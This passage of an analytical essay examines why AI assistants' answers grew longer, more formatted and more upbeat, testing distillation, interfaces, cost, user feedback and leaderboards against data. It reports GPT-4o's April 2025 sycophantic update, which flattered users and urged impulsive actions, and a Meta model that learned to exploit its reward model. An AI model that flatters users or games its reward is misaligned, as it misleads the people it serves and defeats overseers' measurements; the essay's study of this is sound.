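The method can't show which model copied which either. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was trained on a lot of synthetic data, and the classifier attributed most of its answers to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. But when ChatGPT was left out, the classifier attributed 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, and when DeepSeek was left out, it attributed 76 per cent of DeepSeek's to Phi-4. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, months before Phi-4, so it can't have got its style from Phi-4. Shared sources of text or similar preference tuning could produce the same resemblance without any distillation.

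In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a larger study of convergence in what models say, Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and when asked to describe a set of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but mention shared data sources and contamination from synthetic data as possibilities.

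A similarity score of 0.71 may mean little more than that two models answered the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

Some convergence remained, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But that study had no human answers for comparison, and people might also produce many similar slogans for phone cases. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the measure can't distinguish shared ideas from a shared house style. It is therefore weak evidence that models' ideas have converged, and even weaker evidence about headings or emojis, because it doesn't count them.

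### Tracing a model's teacher

Newer methods are meant to identify a particular teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that the similarity of two models' outputs doesn't reliably reveal which one taught the other. Recurring patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better. Their accuracy was well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five candidates, but still far from perfect. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) had some success identifying DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of a smaller reasoning model.

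A 2026 method called SCOUT did better, using only the text that models produce. Its test cases were public models that descended from students of DeepSeek-R1 and that other groups had trained further by fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that SCOUT identified the documented teacher in every case. An inherited signature can therefore survive later training, including preference tuning. The signature does not have to consist of features that readers notice, such as bold text.

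Applying such methods to the big commercial assistants is harder. SCOUT chose from a fixed list of candidate teachers, and the researchers could check its results because the models' history was public. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds that detection is easier when an earlier version of the suspected student is available, because the two versions can be compared. It also warns that models' lineages are already "deeply entangled", because one candidate teacher may have learned from another. A model that resembles ChatGPT may have learned from another model that resembles it.

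### What distillation can't explain

Distillation is a good explanation for why open models from different groups sounded alike in 2023 and 2024. Many were trained on the same few datasets, and the experiments with Llama and Gemma show that this makes models sound more alike. Distillation is a much weaker explanation for the later growth in length, headings and emojis.

A model trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 learned the style of that year, which was briefer and much plainer than what came later. Early imitation could have spread numbered lists, closing summaries and a confident tone. Emojis must have come mostly from somewhere else, because they were still rare on Chatbot Arena in summer 2024, more than a year after Vicuna's release.

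OpenAI's own models also changed, though no older assistant had GPT-4o's style for OpenAI to copy. OpenAI could have trained new models on its previous models' answers, but copying alone would have kept the old style. To change the style, someone would also have had to select the longer or more polished answers, which is effectively preference tuning.

The classifier attributed many of Grok-2's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to ChatGPT, yet by 2025 xAI's and Google's models were wordier than OpenAI's. Imitation training penalises a model for writing longer answers than the examples it learns from. Even if these models learned from ChatGPT, the extra length must therefore have another source, such as selective filtering of the examples, a judge's preferences or the company's own tuning.

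Later distillation could still have spread the newer style. A company that trained a model on GPT-4o's answers in early 2025 would also have copied their headings and bold text. OpenAI's style choices would then have affected users of other companies' models, even if those companies had ignored leaderboards.

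## Interface, product and capability explanations

Distillation can spread a style only after some company has adopted it. Votes and preference tuning may have produced the newer style, but ordinary product decisions may have done so too. A company may have added headings because its app could display them, or allowed longer answers because tokens became cheaper. It may have told its raters to favour thorough answers, or trained on its own users' reactions. More capable models may also need more space for their answers. These explanations imply different things about where and when style should change, and several of those predictions are wrong.

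### What the screen can display

A Markdown table is easy to read in a chat window, but software that doesn't render Markdown shows it as a jumble of vertical bars and hyphens. A company whose main product is a chat window therefore has a good reason to train its models to use tables, while a company that sells access through an API, which lets other firms' software call a model, has a reason not to. If the display determines how much formatting a model uses, the same model should use much less through the API than in the chat window.

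GPT-5 fits this prediction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the model does not use Markdown by default in the API, because some applications can't display it. The chat version of GPT-5 used more bold text than GPT-4o on most of the Chatbot Arena prompts in *Feedback Forensics*.

The plain default caused problems for other organisations' chat services. Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* warns people who use the university's chat service that GPT-5 no longer formats code and equations and suggests a system prompt that restores the formatting. OpenAI recommends a similar instruction and advises repeating it every three to five messages if the model stops following it in a long conversation.

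Other models fit this explanation less well. A developer complained about GPT-5's new default in *Is it possible to enforce gpt-5 to output markdown for code output*, a post on OpenAI's forum, because GPT-4 models had always sent code and equations in Markdown. DeepSeek-V3.2 also answered a one-word question with bullet points in a test that used no app and no system prompt. These models used chat formatting whether or not a screen could display it, so training must have made them format answers this way in general.

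Markdown display also can't explain differences between companies or changes over time. Anthropic's app shows Markdown too, but Claude used little of it. Chatbot Arena displayed Markdown in both 2024 and 2025, yet headings rose from 1.3 to 3.4 per 1,000 tokens. Chat windows made formatting worthwhile, but something else must have led models to use more of it.

Voice would be a stricter test. If the screen matters, spoken answers should contain no formatting, since listeners can't hear it, and should probably be shorter, since listeners can't skim. Their tone could still change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a June 2025 update that gave ChatGPT's voice more natural pauses and emphasis and made it better at expressing empathy and sarcasm. Comparing typed and spoken answers from the same model would show how much of its style depends on the screen, but the notes don't include this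 comparison.

### Cheaper tokens and higher limits

Every token takes computing time, so a company that charges a flat subscription spends more when its model's answers are longer. As tokens become cheaper, the company has less reason to keep answers short. Developers also set a maximum length for a single answer, and raising it could allow longer ones.

Length limits can't explain much of the growth in answers to exam questions. Claude 2 averaged 200 tokens on GPQA but 364 on the mock AIME, so it could have written much longer GPQA answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 also wrote more on MATH level 5 than on GPQA. Later models wrote longer GPQA answers, but many of these would have fit within the old limits. Limits matter more for tasks such as drafting a whole report.

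In Epoch AI's data, larger models don't consistently write shorter answers. They should if cost kept answers short, because each of their tokens takes more computation. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet, and it averaged 919 tokens on GPQA. GPT-4.1, released two months later, averaged 797. Among Anthropic's models from October 2024, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 296 tokens, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 354. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote almost the same amount.

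Falling costs may still have allowed answers to get longer in general, since a company would have resisted much longer answers if each one had remained expensive. This is hard to test without knowing what companies paid to run their models. But cost does not explain the change in tone, and it explains very little of the change in formatting, because an emoji or a pair of asterisks adds only a few tokens.

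### Instructions to raters and example answers

Companies can also ask for a style through written instructions to annotators. Caoui lists these instructions, along with training data and reward models, among the choices that determine whether a model is concise or elaborate. If a guideline tells raters to prefer complete answers, the resulting preference for length comes from the company rather than the raters. Chatbot Arena's voters receive no such guideline, so researchers can't detect its influence from their votes.

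Most companies keep these instructions private. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written "by humans or existing models", then uses reinforcement learning. An existing model's habits could therefore pass to its successor even if nobody wrote them into a guideline. The post doesn't say whether OpenAI asked the human writers for long or heavily formatted answers.

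*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two replies and rewrote poor replies according to written guidelines. Before releasing a version, the team also checked measures including the share of replies with a list, the share with an emoji and the share with positive sentiment. One measure, "wall-of-text failure", counted long replies without proper structure as a fault.

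A rule like that encourages formatting whether or not voters like it. But Meta's team also worked to limit the influence of style. It filtered pairs of replies by their differences in length and number of emojis to keep the reward model from relying on those features. It also tracked phrases such as "I feel like" in case they became associated with high scores.

A developer could find out which stage of training is responsible by comparing a model's replies after each one. Longer replies should appear after the first fine-tuning if example answers cause them, and later if raters' choices do. To find the stage responsible in their own models, Nie and colleagues compared the style of replies after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The same comparison for ChatGPT or Gemini would be much better evidence than the finished models' answers.

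### Feedback from the product's own users

Companies with popular apps can learn what people like from their own users. They can count approving clicks, or run an A/B test, in which some users get a new model and the company checks whether they use the app more than users who kept the old one. If this feedback shapes style, a model should gain the features that its particular feedback rewards, even without a public leaderboard.

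OpenAI has used evidence of what users prefer to choose versions of GPT-4o for ChatGPT. In August 2024, it released an update that users tended to prefer in its experiments, but said it couldn't yet describe exactly how the answers differed. A company in that position could easily select for a style feature without intending to.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced "Increased emoji usage" as one of GPT-4o's improvements and asked users what they thought. This is the clearest public evidence of where some of the new emojis came from, because Chatbot Arena's voters had shown no preference for them. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether it had planned the change or had noticed it after training and decided to keep it. In March the company reported fewer emojis and "fewer markdown hierarchies", which seems to conflict with that version's heavy use of headings in Caoui's data. Both can be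 true if the January version, which Caoui's data probably don't include, used even more headings.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The next update became the best-known case of user feedback changing an assistant's tone. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update improved the model's intelligence and personality but conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, The Decoder reported. The new version was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

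Users soon found that the new version flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

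In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller post about the training on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

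A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the training reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{main}} + w_2 r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

The main reward is 0.3 lower for a flattering answer, and the thumbs reward is 0.5 higher. With all the weight on the main reward, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.3. If the weights become 0.6 for the main reward and 0.4 for the thumbs reward, flattery raises the total by 0.02 (−0.18 + 0.20).

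With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples of preference tuning, the old reward multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e⁻³, or 0.05. The new one multiplies them by e^0.2, or 1.2, which makes the odds about 25 times as high as under the old reward. The main reward still penalises flattery as much as before, but it has less weight. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

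OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release. Its automatic evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and other qualities, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to check by hand. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

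That response was a poor safeguard because OpenAI's A/B tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a reward based on their votes will make the model more flattering, and a test based on the same votes will show an improvement. The tests also measured which answers people preferred and how much they used ChatGPT, but flattery could improve those results too, at least for a while.

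Reporters later described the decision as a conflict inside the company. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. OpenAI's own account puts more emphasis on users liking the model but also lists usage patterns among the test results.

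The new reward can't explain all of ChatGPT's agreeableness, because the April update seems to have worsened an existing tendency. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

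OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a test that removes only the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the episode shows that a company can release a more flattering assistant because its own users' feedback looks good. Developers couldn't yet call this version through the API, so OpenAI is unlikely to have based the release on a public leaderboard ranking.

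#### Which feedback rewards which style

Meta's controlled test of training on heart reactions is stronger evidence of cause, and it also shows that replies can become more cheerful without becoming longer if the developer controls for length. Han and colleagues chose a reward model whose scores had little correlation with length. Average reply length rose by only 1 per cent with the smaller weight on hearts and fell by 2 per cent with the larger one.

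The heart-trained models also learned to end conversations, because people often gave hearts to farewells. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2 per cent with the smaller weight and 2.8 per cent with the larger one. Both models asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. ChatGPT instead moved towards ending its answers with an offer of more help.

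The difference may come from the kind of feedback each company used. For its character chats, Meta selected training replies partly by predicting whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. Rewarding replies that get users to write again would favour ending with a question or an offer, while rewarding hearts favours a warm goodbye. OpenAI hasn't said which feedback, if any, encouraged ChatGPT's closing offers, but a company could test this explanation by changing the reward and counting how often answers end in each way.

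A live test can catch some of the problems that training on feedback creates. Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version of the character model higher than the eleventh in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on real users' conversations, but in a live test people engaged with the new version 2.9 per cent less deeply. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A live test would have been less useful for OpenAI's problem, because people did like its answers.

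Users can also influence product decisions by complaining, without voting on a leaderboard. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back. When it announced the model's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying subscribers had asked for more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model. Caoui attributes the return to users' attachment to GPT-4o's style, even though GPT-5 was more capable. These subscribers may not have been typical users.

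### Longer working and more accurate answers

If a model has no separate reasoning phase, writing out intermediate steps in its answer can help it get the answer right. Training that rewards correct answers to math or coding problems may therefore lengthen answers even if nobody prefers long ones. If this explanation is right, updates that make a model's answers longer should also make them more accurate.

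Epoch AI records accuracy as well as length, so its data allow a test on successive versions of the same model.

| Model and versions | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy | MATH level 5 tokens | MATH level 5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June to November 2023 | 216 to 532 | 31% to 42% | 349 to 765 | 23% to 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May to September 2024 | 357 to 441 | 46% to 57% | 445 to 571 | 41% to 70% |
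| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 588 to 726 | 49% to 48% | 671 to 791 | 51% to 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 | 421 to 354 | 54% to 55% | 440 to 451 | 52% to 57% |
| Mistral Large 2, July to November 2024 | 475 to 582 | 49% to 51% | 568 to 652 | 45% to 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 to March 2025 | 611 to 1,163 | 57% to 68% | 1,047 to 1,499 | 65% to 76% |

DeepSeek-V3 fits the prediction well. Its GPQA answers became 90 per cent longer and its accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. On the mock AIME, its average answer grew from 1,866 to 3,179 tokens and its accuracy rose from 16 to 38 per cent. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model, R1, between the two versions of V3, so training on reasoning is a plausible cause of both changes. GPT-4's first big increase in length also came with much better scores.

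GPT-4o is the clearest exception. Its answers became longer on all three tests without becoming more accurate. It scored 6 per cent on the mock AIME both times, and its one-point drop on GPQA Diamond means little because that test has only about 200 questions. On the day the November version was released, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, advertising more natural writing and, for uploaded files, "more thorough responses". The extra length didn't come from a greater ability to solve these problems, but it could have had some other benefit, such as better writing, that exam scores can't measure.

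Three models in the table lengthened their GPQA answers by 22 or 23 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose 11 points, Mistral Large 2's rose two and GPT-4o's fell one, so added length is a poor guide to how much a model improved.

Models could also improve without writing more, even on problems that need working. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA answers became 16 per cent shorter with no loss of accuracy, although its answers on the other two tests grew slightly. On MATH level 5, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 averaged 615 tokens with 47 per cent accuracy, compared with 765 tokens and 40 per cent for the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

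These comparisons can't show whether length caused any of the gains, because an update changes other things too. Switching reasoning on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better test. With reasoning on, its accuracy rose from 66 to 77 per cent on GPQA and from 22 to 58 per cent on the mock AIME. The extra reasoning helped, but most of it took place outside the visible answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the wordiest models in both Chatbot Arena's and Scale AI's comparisons, even though it reasons before it answers. A separate reasoning phase should make visible answers shorter, because the model no longer has to work through the problem in them, so their length must have had another cause. The model may have had more useful things to include, but showing that would require readers to judge whether the extra text was useful.

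### Which features each explanation can cover

The table compares how well each explanation accounts for the main changes in style.

| Explanation | Length | Headings, lists and tables | Emojis | Upbeat tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat windows that display Markdown | Little | Made them useful, but can't explain their growth | No | No |
| Cheaper tokens | May have allowed growth | Very little | No | No |
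| Written instructions and examples | Possible | Possible, and Meta penalised unstructured text | Possible | Possible |
| Product feedback and decisions | Possible | Possible | Partly, at OpenAI | Yes, with the strongest evidence |
| Greater capability | Yes, on some hard problems | Perhaps, when there is more to organise | No | No |

Capability and cost explain the rise in emojis less well than they explain the other changes. Emojis became far more common on Chatbot Arena within a year, but models don't need them to solve harder problems, and cheaper tokens are no reason to add them. Deliberate choices, users' feedback and the preferences of judge models are much more plausible causes.

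The increase in length is harder to divide among causes, because nearly every explanation could have contributed and some depend on others. A company might let answers grow only because tokens were cheap, then keep the longer answers because users liked them. Removing either condition could have prevented the change, so no division of the added length between cost and feedback would be correct.

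## Testing whether leaderboards caused the drift

The leaderboards' effect is the difference between how assistants answered in mid-2025 and how they would have answered if no public site had ever ranked them by users' votes or supplied companies with those votes. Without such sites, companies would still have hired raters, tuned their models on the raters' choices and watched how people used their apps. Nobody can observe how the resulting assistants would have answered, so researchers have to find real models that can stand in for them.

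### Why ratings and length can rise together

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In this case, users' tastes affect an assistant's style along three paths:

- Tastes → votes on Chatbot Arena → ratings and vote data → a company's training and choice of versions → style
- Tastes → comparisons by paid raters → reward model → style
- Tastes → clicks and return visits in the company's own app → product decisions → style

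Capability also affects style, because a more capable model may have more to include in its answers. Both capability and style affect how people vote. One company's style can also influence another's, through distillation or deliberate imitation.

Models with longer answers can have higher ratings even if no company ever looks at a leaderboard. Suppose company A tunes its model hard on its paid raters' choices and gets 900-token answers, while company B tunes lightly and gets 500-token answers. If Arena voters share the raters' tastes and value every extra 100 tokens at about 10 points, A's longer answers raise its rating by about 40 points. Ratings and length rise together because both depend on the same tastes. Capability can produce the same pattern if more capable models write longer answers.

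Style control doesn't solve this problem, because its coefficients describe how style affects votes, not how companies changed their models' style in response to votes. The randomised trials that Li and colleagues hoped to run would measure voters' preferences more reliably, but would have the same limitation.

Researchers could make several comparisons that bear on the question more directly, each with its own assumption.

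| Comparison | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Style before and after Chatbot Arena became prominent | Nothing else changed style at the same time |
| Companies that dealt with the leaderboard a lot and companies that didn't | Without it, both groups' styles would have changed equally |
| Two versions of one model, one of them made for Chatbot Arena | The versions differ only because of Chatbot Arena |
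| Style before and after the ranking adjusted for style | Companies cared about the adjusted ranking, and nothing else changed |
| Models trained with and without Arena data | Small experiments resemble what large companies do |

### Timing

OpenAI's biggest jump in length came while Chatbot Arena was still small. GPT-4's answers to GPQA questions were about 2.5 times as long in the version released on 6 November 2023 as in the June version. The site's operator cited 90,000 votes in a post on 27 October, when its account had about 14,000 followers, according to copies of its posts on LunarCrush. By April 2025, LMArena reported more than 3 million votes, 400 models and 300 tests of unreleased models.

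LunarCrush is a weak source, but the difference is so large that even a threefold error would hardly matter. The operator also dates most of the growth later. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (September 2024) described the site as having matured "over the past year".

A small site could still have influenced OpenAI if the right engineers read it, but two other releases from that month make this less likely. On the same day as the new GPT-4, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that averaged only 98 tokens on GPQA, according to Epoch AI. Claude 2.1 followed two weeks later with an average of 220 tokens, up from 200 for Claude 2. If OpenAI lengthened its answers to win votes, it did so only for its best model. That is possible, since companies care most about the rank of their best model, but a simpler explanation for the jump is that the new GPT-4 showed better working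 on hard problems.

The growth in the length of OpenAI's answers slowed as Chatbot Arena became famous. Their average length on GPQA rose by a factor of 2.5 in the five months before November 2023, then by a factor of 1.5 in the 17 months to April 2025.

The timing fits formatting and emojis better, because both spread rapidly on Chatbot Arena after summer 2024. But emojis by themselves won no extra votes there, so companies had no obvious reason to add them to raise their rank. Leaderboards more plausibly explain the growth in headings and bold text, which voters slightly preferred. Even so, the growth in those months would look the same if it came from companies doing more preference tuning on their own data.

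### Companies with more and less exposure

If leaderboards lengthened answers, the companies most involved with them should have changed most. Singh and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta reached much higher peak shares of Chatbot Arena's battles than other companies' models. Epoch AI's counts allow a rough comparison of three of these companies with three others. (xAI has no entry from mid-2024.)

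| Company | First model | GPQA tokens | Later model | GPQA tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More exposed** | | | | | |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 588 | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 797 | +209 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 357 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 2025 | 625 | +268 |
| Meta | Llama 3-70B, April 2024 | 306 | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 885 | +579 |
| **Less exposed** | | | | | |
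| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 421 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 591 | +171 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 475 | Mistral Large 2, November 2024 | 582 | +107 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 335 | Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | 613 | +278 |

The more exposed companies' answers grew by 352 tokens on average and the others' by 185, a difference of 167. Most of that difference depends on which model starts Meta's series. If it is Llama 3.1-70B, which came out in July 2024 and averaged 677 tokens per answer, the difference shrinks to 43.

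Six companies are also too few to rule out chance. There are 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, and three of those would produce a difference of at least 167 tokens in favour of the first group. Even if the answers of all three exposed companies had grown more than those of the other three, that result would occur by chance one time in 20.

The change in tone looks like stronger evidence of a leaderboard effect, since the three exposed companies' models became more upbeat on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's barely did. But the companies' vocabulary diverged too. Caoui measured it with the SMOG index, which uses the number of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. OpenAI's models became easier to read, while Anthropic's became harder. Caoui suggests that the companies may be positioning their products differently or aiming at different users, which could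 explain the difference in tone even if leaderboards had no effect.

The same objection applies to exposure in general, because companies partly choose it. A company that wants to please casual users has reason both to make its assistant chattier and to test many versions on a site where casual users vote.

### How copying and shared raters bias the comparison

Subtracting one group's change from another's is called difference-in-differences. Invented numbers show more clearly what can go wrong with it. Suppose that the exposed companies' answers grew from 560 to 1,150 tokens and the other companies' from 430 to 560. The estimated effect of exposure is

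$$(1{,}150 - 560) - (560 - 430) = 590 - 130 = 460 \text{ tokens}$$

This estimate assumes that without leaderboards the exposed companies' answers would have grown by 130 tokens, as the other companies' answers did, to 690. It is just as reasonable to assume that they would have grown by the same percentage, which was 30 per cent. They would then have reached 729 tokens, and the estimate would be 421.

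Researchers usually test such an assumption by checking whether the two groups changed in parallel before the cause appeared. There is almost no earlier period to check here, because Singh and colleagues' records of battles begin in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release.

Now suppose that we could see where all the growth came from.

| Source of growth | Exposed companies | Other companies |
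|---|---|---|
| Greater capability and cheaper tokens | 30 | 30 |
| Tuning on paid raters' choices | 240 | 40 |
| Training on the exposed companies' answers | 0 | 60 |
| Leaderboards | 320 | 0 |
| Total | 590 | 130 |

The direct effect of leaderboards on the exposed companies is 320 tokens, so the estimate of 460 is 140 too high. The exposed companies also tuned harder on paid raters' choices, which raises the estimate by 200 tokens. Distillation lengthened the other companies' answers by 60 tokens, and subtracting that growth lowers the estimate by the same amount.

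If both groups had hired the same raters and tuned their models equally hard on the raters' choices, the raters' influence would have cancelled out in the comparison. But shared raters can also hide an effect of leaderboards. If a firm supplying raters to the whole industry taught them to prefer the kind of answer that was winning on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard would influence even companies that had never used it. The comparison would then subtract that influence as though it were ordinary growth.

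If leaderboards made the exposed companies' answers longer, they also caused some of the 60 tokens that other companies copied through distillation. A comparison between companies subtracts those tokens, although an estimate for the whole industry should add them. The evidence that models inherit their teachers' style makes this a serious problem for any such comparison, even with far more than six companies.

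### Two versions of one model

Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of the differences between companies. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick was far chattier than the downloadable version, and the experimental version's style seems to have helped its rating. In April 2025, when Arena adjusted the ranking for tone and emojis as well as formatting, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

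The two versions are good evidence that making a model for a leaderboard can change its style a great deal. They may not measure that effect exactly, because Chatbot Arena may not be the only reason they differ. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for chat, so some of the changes might also have suited its own apps.

The pair is less useful for estimating how leaderboards changed the assistants that people used. That would require comparing the version Meta released with the version it would have released without a leaderboard. Zuckerberg said the released version had none of the tuning for Chatbot Arena, but its answers were still long, averaging 885 tokens on GPQA, about 10 per cent more than Llama 3.3's. Either Meta had other reasons for longer answers, or some of what it learned from testing on the site carried over.

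Other pairs could show whether Maverick was an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists five dated versions of Amazon Nova Experimental Chat between October 2025 and March 2026. Willison reports that Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's battles. If it did the same for the Nova versions, researchers could check whether the answers became longer or more formatted from one version to the next, and compare them with answers from the Nova models that Amazon released. The leaderboard also lists chat versions of OpenAI's models separately from the reasoning versions, but OpenAI made the chat versions for ChatGPT's users too.

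### Style control as a natural experiment

A change in the ranking's rules offers another test. Under the original formula, a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer gained about 43 points over an otherwise equal model. After adjustment for style, the extra length should add roughly nothing. If companies had been lengthening and formatting answers to gain rank, both trends should have slowed once the adjusted ranking mattered most.

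It is uncertain when style control became the default. LMSYS introduced it on 28 August 2024 as an additional view, without changing the headline ranking. In its relaunch post of May 2025, LMArena mentioned style control as a feature but didn't call it the default. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its leaderboard for search assistants would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, because style affected votes differently there. The announcement makes sense only if other leaderboards already used style control by default. The changelog starts on 14 July 2025 and doesn't record the switch, so the switch probably happened before then. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists style control as the default view for text in October 2026.

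The optional style control view of 2024 didn't stop formatting from spreading. Headings became more than twice as dense between Caoui's two periods of data, which fall on either side of it. Formatting might have spread faster without style control, but no comparable measurement from 2023 shows the earlier rate. Companies also had little reason to change course while the ranking that most people saw still rewarded length.

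The 2024 formula adjusted only for length, headings, bold text and lists, so companies seeking a high adjusted rank would still have gained from other features that voters liked. If leaderboards caused the drift, those other features should have grown more. Growth in the adjusted features ranged from a factor of 1.8 for length to 4.7 for headings, while tables and emojis, which the formula did not adjust for, grew by factors of about 5 and about 7.

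This is the expected pattern, but it is weak evidence. A feature that starts in 2 per cent of answers has much more room to multiply than one that is already common, and headings grew almost as fast as tables despite the adjustment. Tables fit the explanation best, because Caoui found that they raised an answer's odds of winning. Emojis don't fit it at all, because they didn't help answers win votes.

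A fair test of the switch to style control by default would need models trained after mid-2025 and logs from 2026. The search leaderboard could serve as a comparison group because Arena did not initially adjust it for style. If rank was driving style, then from August 2025 answers from companies' search assistants should have become longer and more heavily formatted at a faster rate than answers from their chat assistants. The main risk is that search assistants changed for other reasons, such as new ways of showing sources.

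Even a clear result would cover only part of the leaderboard's influence, because style control changes the ranking but not the votes. If a company trains a reward model on the raw votes, its assistant will still learn to write long answers. Slower growth in formatting would be evidence that companies had been trying to raise their rank, but continued growth wouldn't rule out an effect from Arena's data.

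Scale AI also built style control into the rival leaderboard it introduced in September 2025, so companies couldn't get credit for longer answers by switching to that ranking.

### Training with and without Arena data

An experiment is the surest way to establish a cause, because the researchers decide which models get the data. Singh and colleagues came closest to the experiment needed here when they trained three versions of a small Cohere model on data with different shares of Arena examples, but they didn't measure style.

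The missing measurement would be easy to add because each version answered the same 500 prompts for GPT-4o to judge. Anyone with those answers could count their tokens, headings and bold spans. If the version trained on the most Arena data wrote much longer answers, that would show that the data can change style and help explain why that version won so much more often.

Two features of the set-up would still complicate the result. The Arena examples replaced other training data, which covered mathematics, code, several languages and following instructions. A version with more Arena data therefore had fewer short mathematical answers, which could by itself make its average answer longer. The Arena answers also come from many companies' assistants, so a model trained on them may copy those assistants' style whether or not voters liked it.

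Researchers could separate these effects by training three models on the same Arena prompts but with different answers. The first would learn from answers written by the company's own assistant, the second from a randomly chosen answer from each battle, and the third from the winning answer. Comparing the second and third models would show the effect of the votes, and comparing the first and second would show the effect of copying other assistants.

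The votes might have only a small effect if researchers used them just to select training examples. In one early set of Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, so a random answer would average 176. A model that imitates winners should therefore write about 16 words (9 per cent) more than one that imitates random answers. Training a reward model on the same votes could have a much larger effect, because preference tuning amplifies small differences. A complete experiment should include both a model trained by imitation and one trained with a reward model or DPO.

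Such an experiment would show how Arena data can change a model, but not how much of it companies used. Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, which invested in LMArena, called the site's data an "indispensable ingredient" in how leading companies improve their products. He had an interest in saying so, and the companies haven't published what share of their training data comes from Arena.

### Tastes peculiar to Arena voters

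The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that paid raters and app users want the same things as Chatbot Arena voters. Researchers could distinguish this from the leaderboard's influence by looking for features that only Arena voters reward. If assistants learned mainly from Arena, their answers should have those features as well as the greater length that all three groups prefer.

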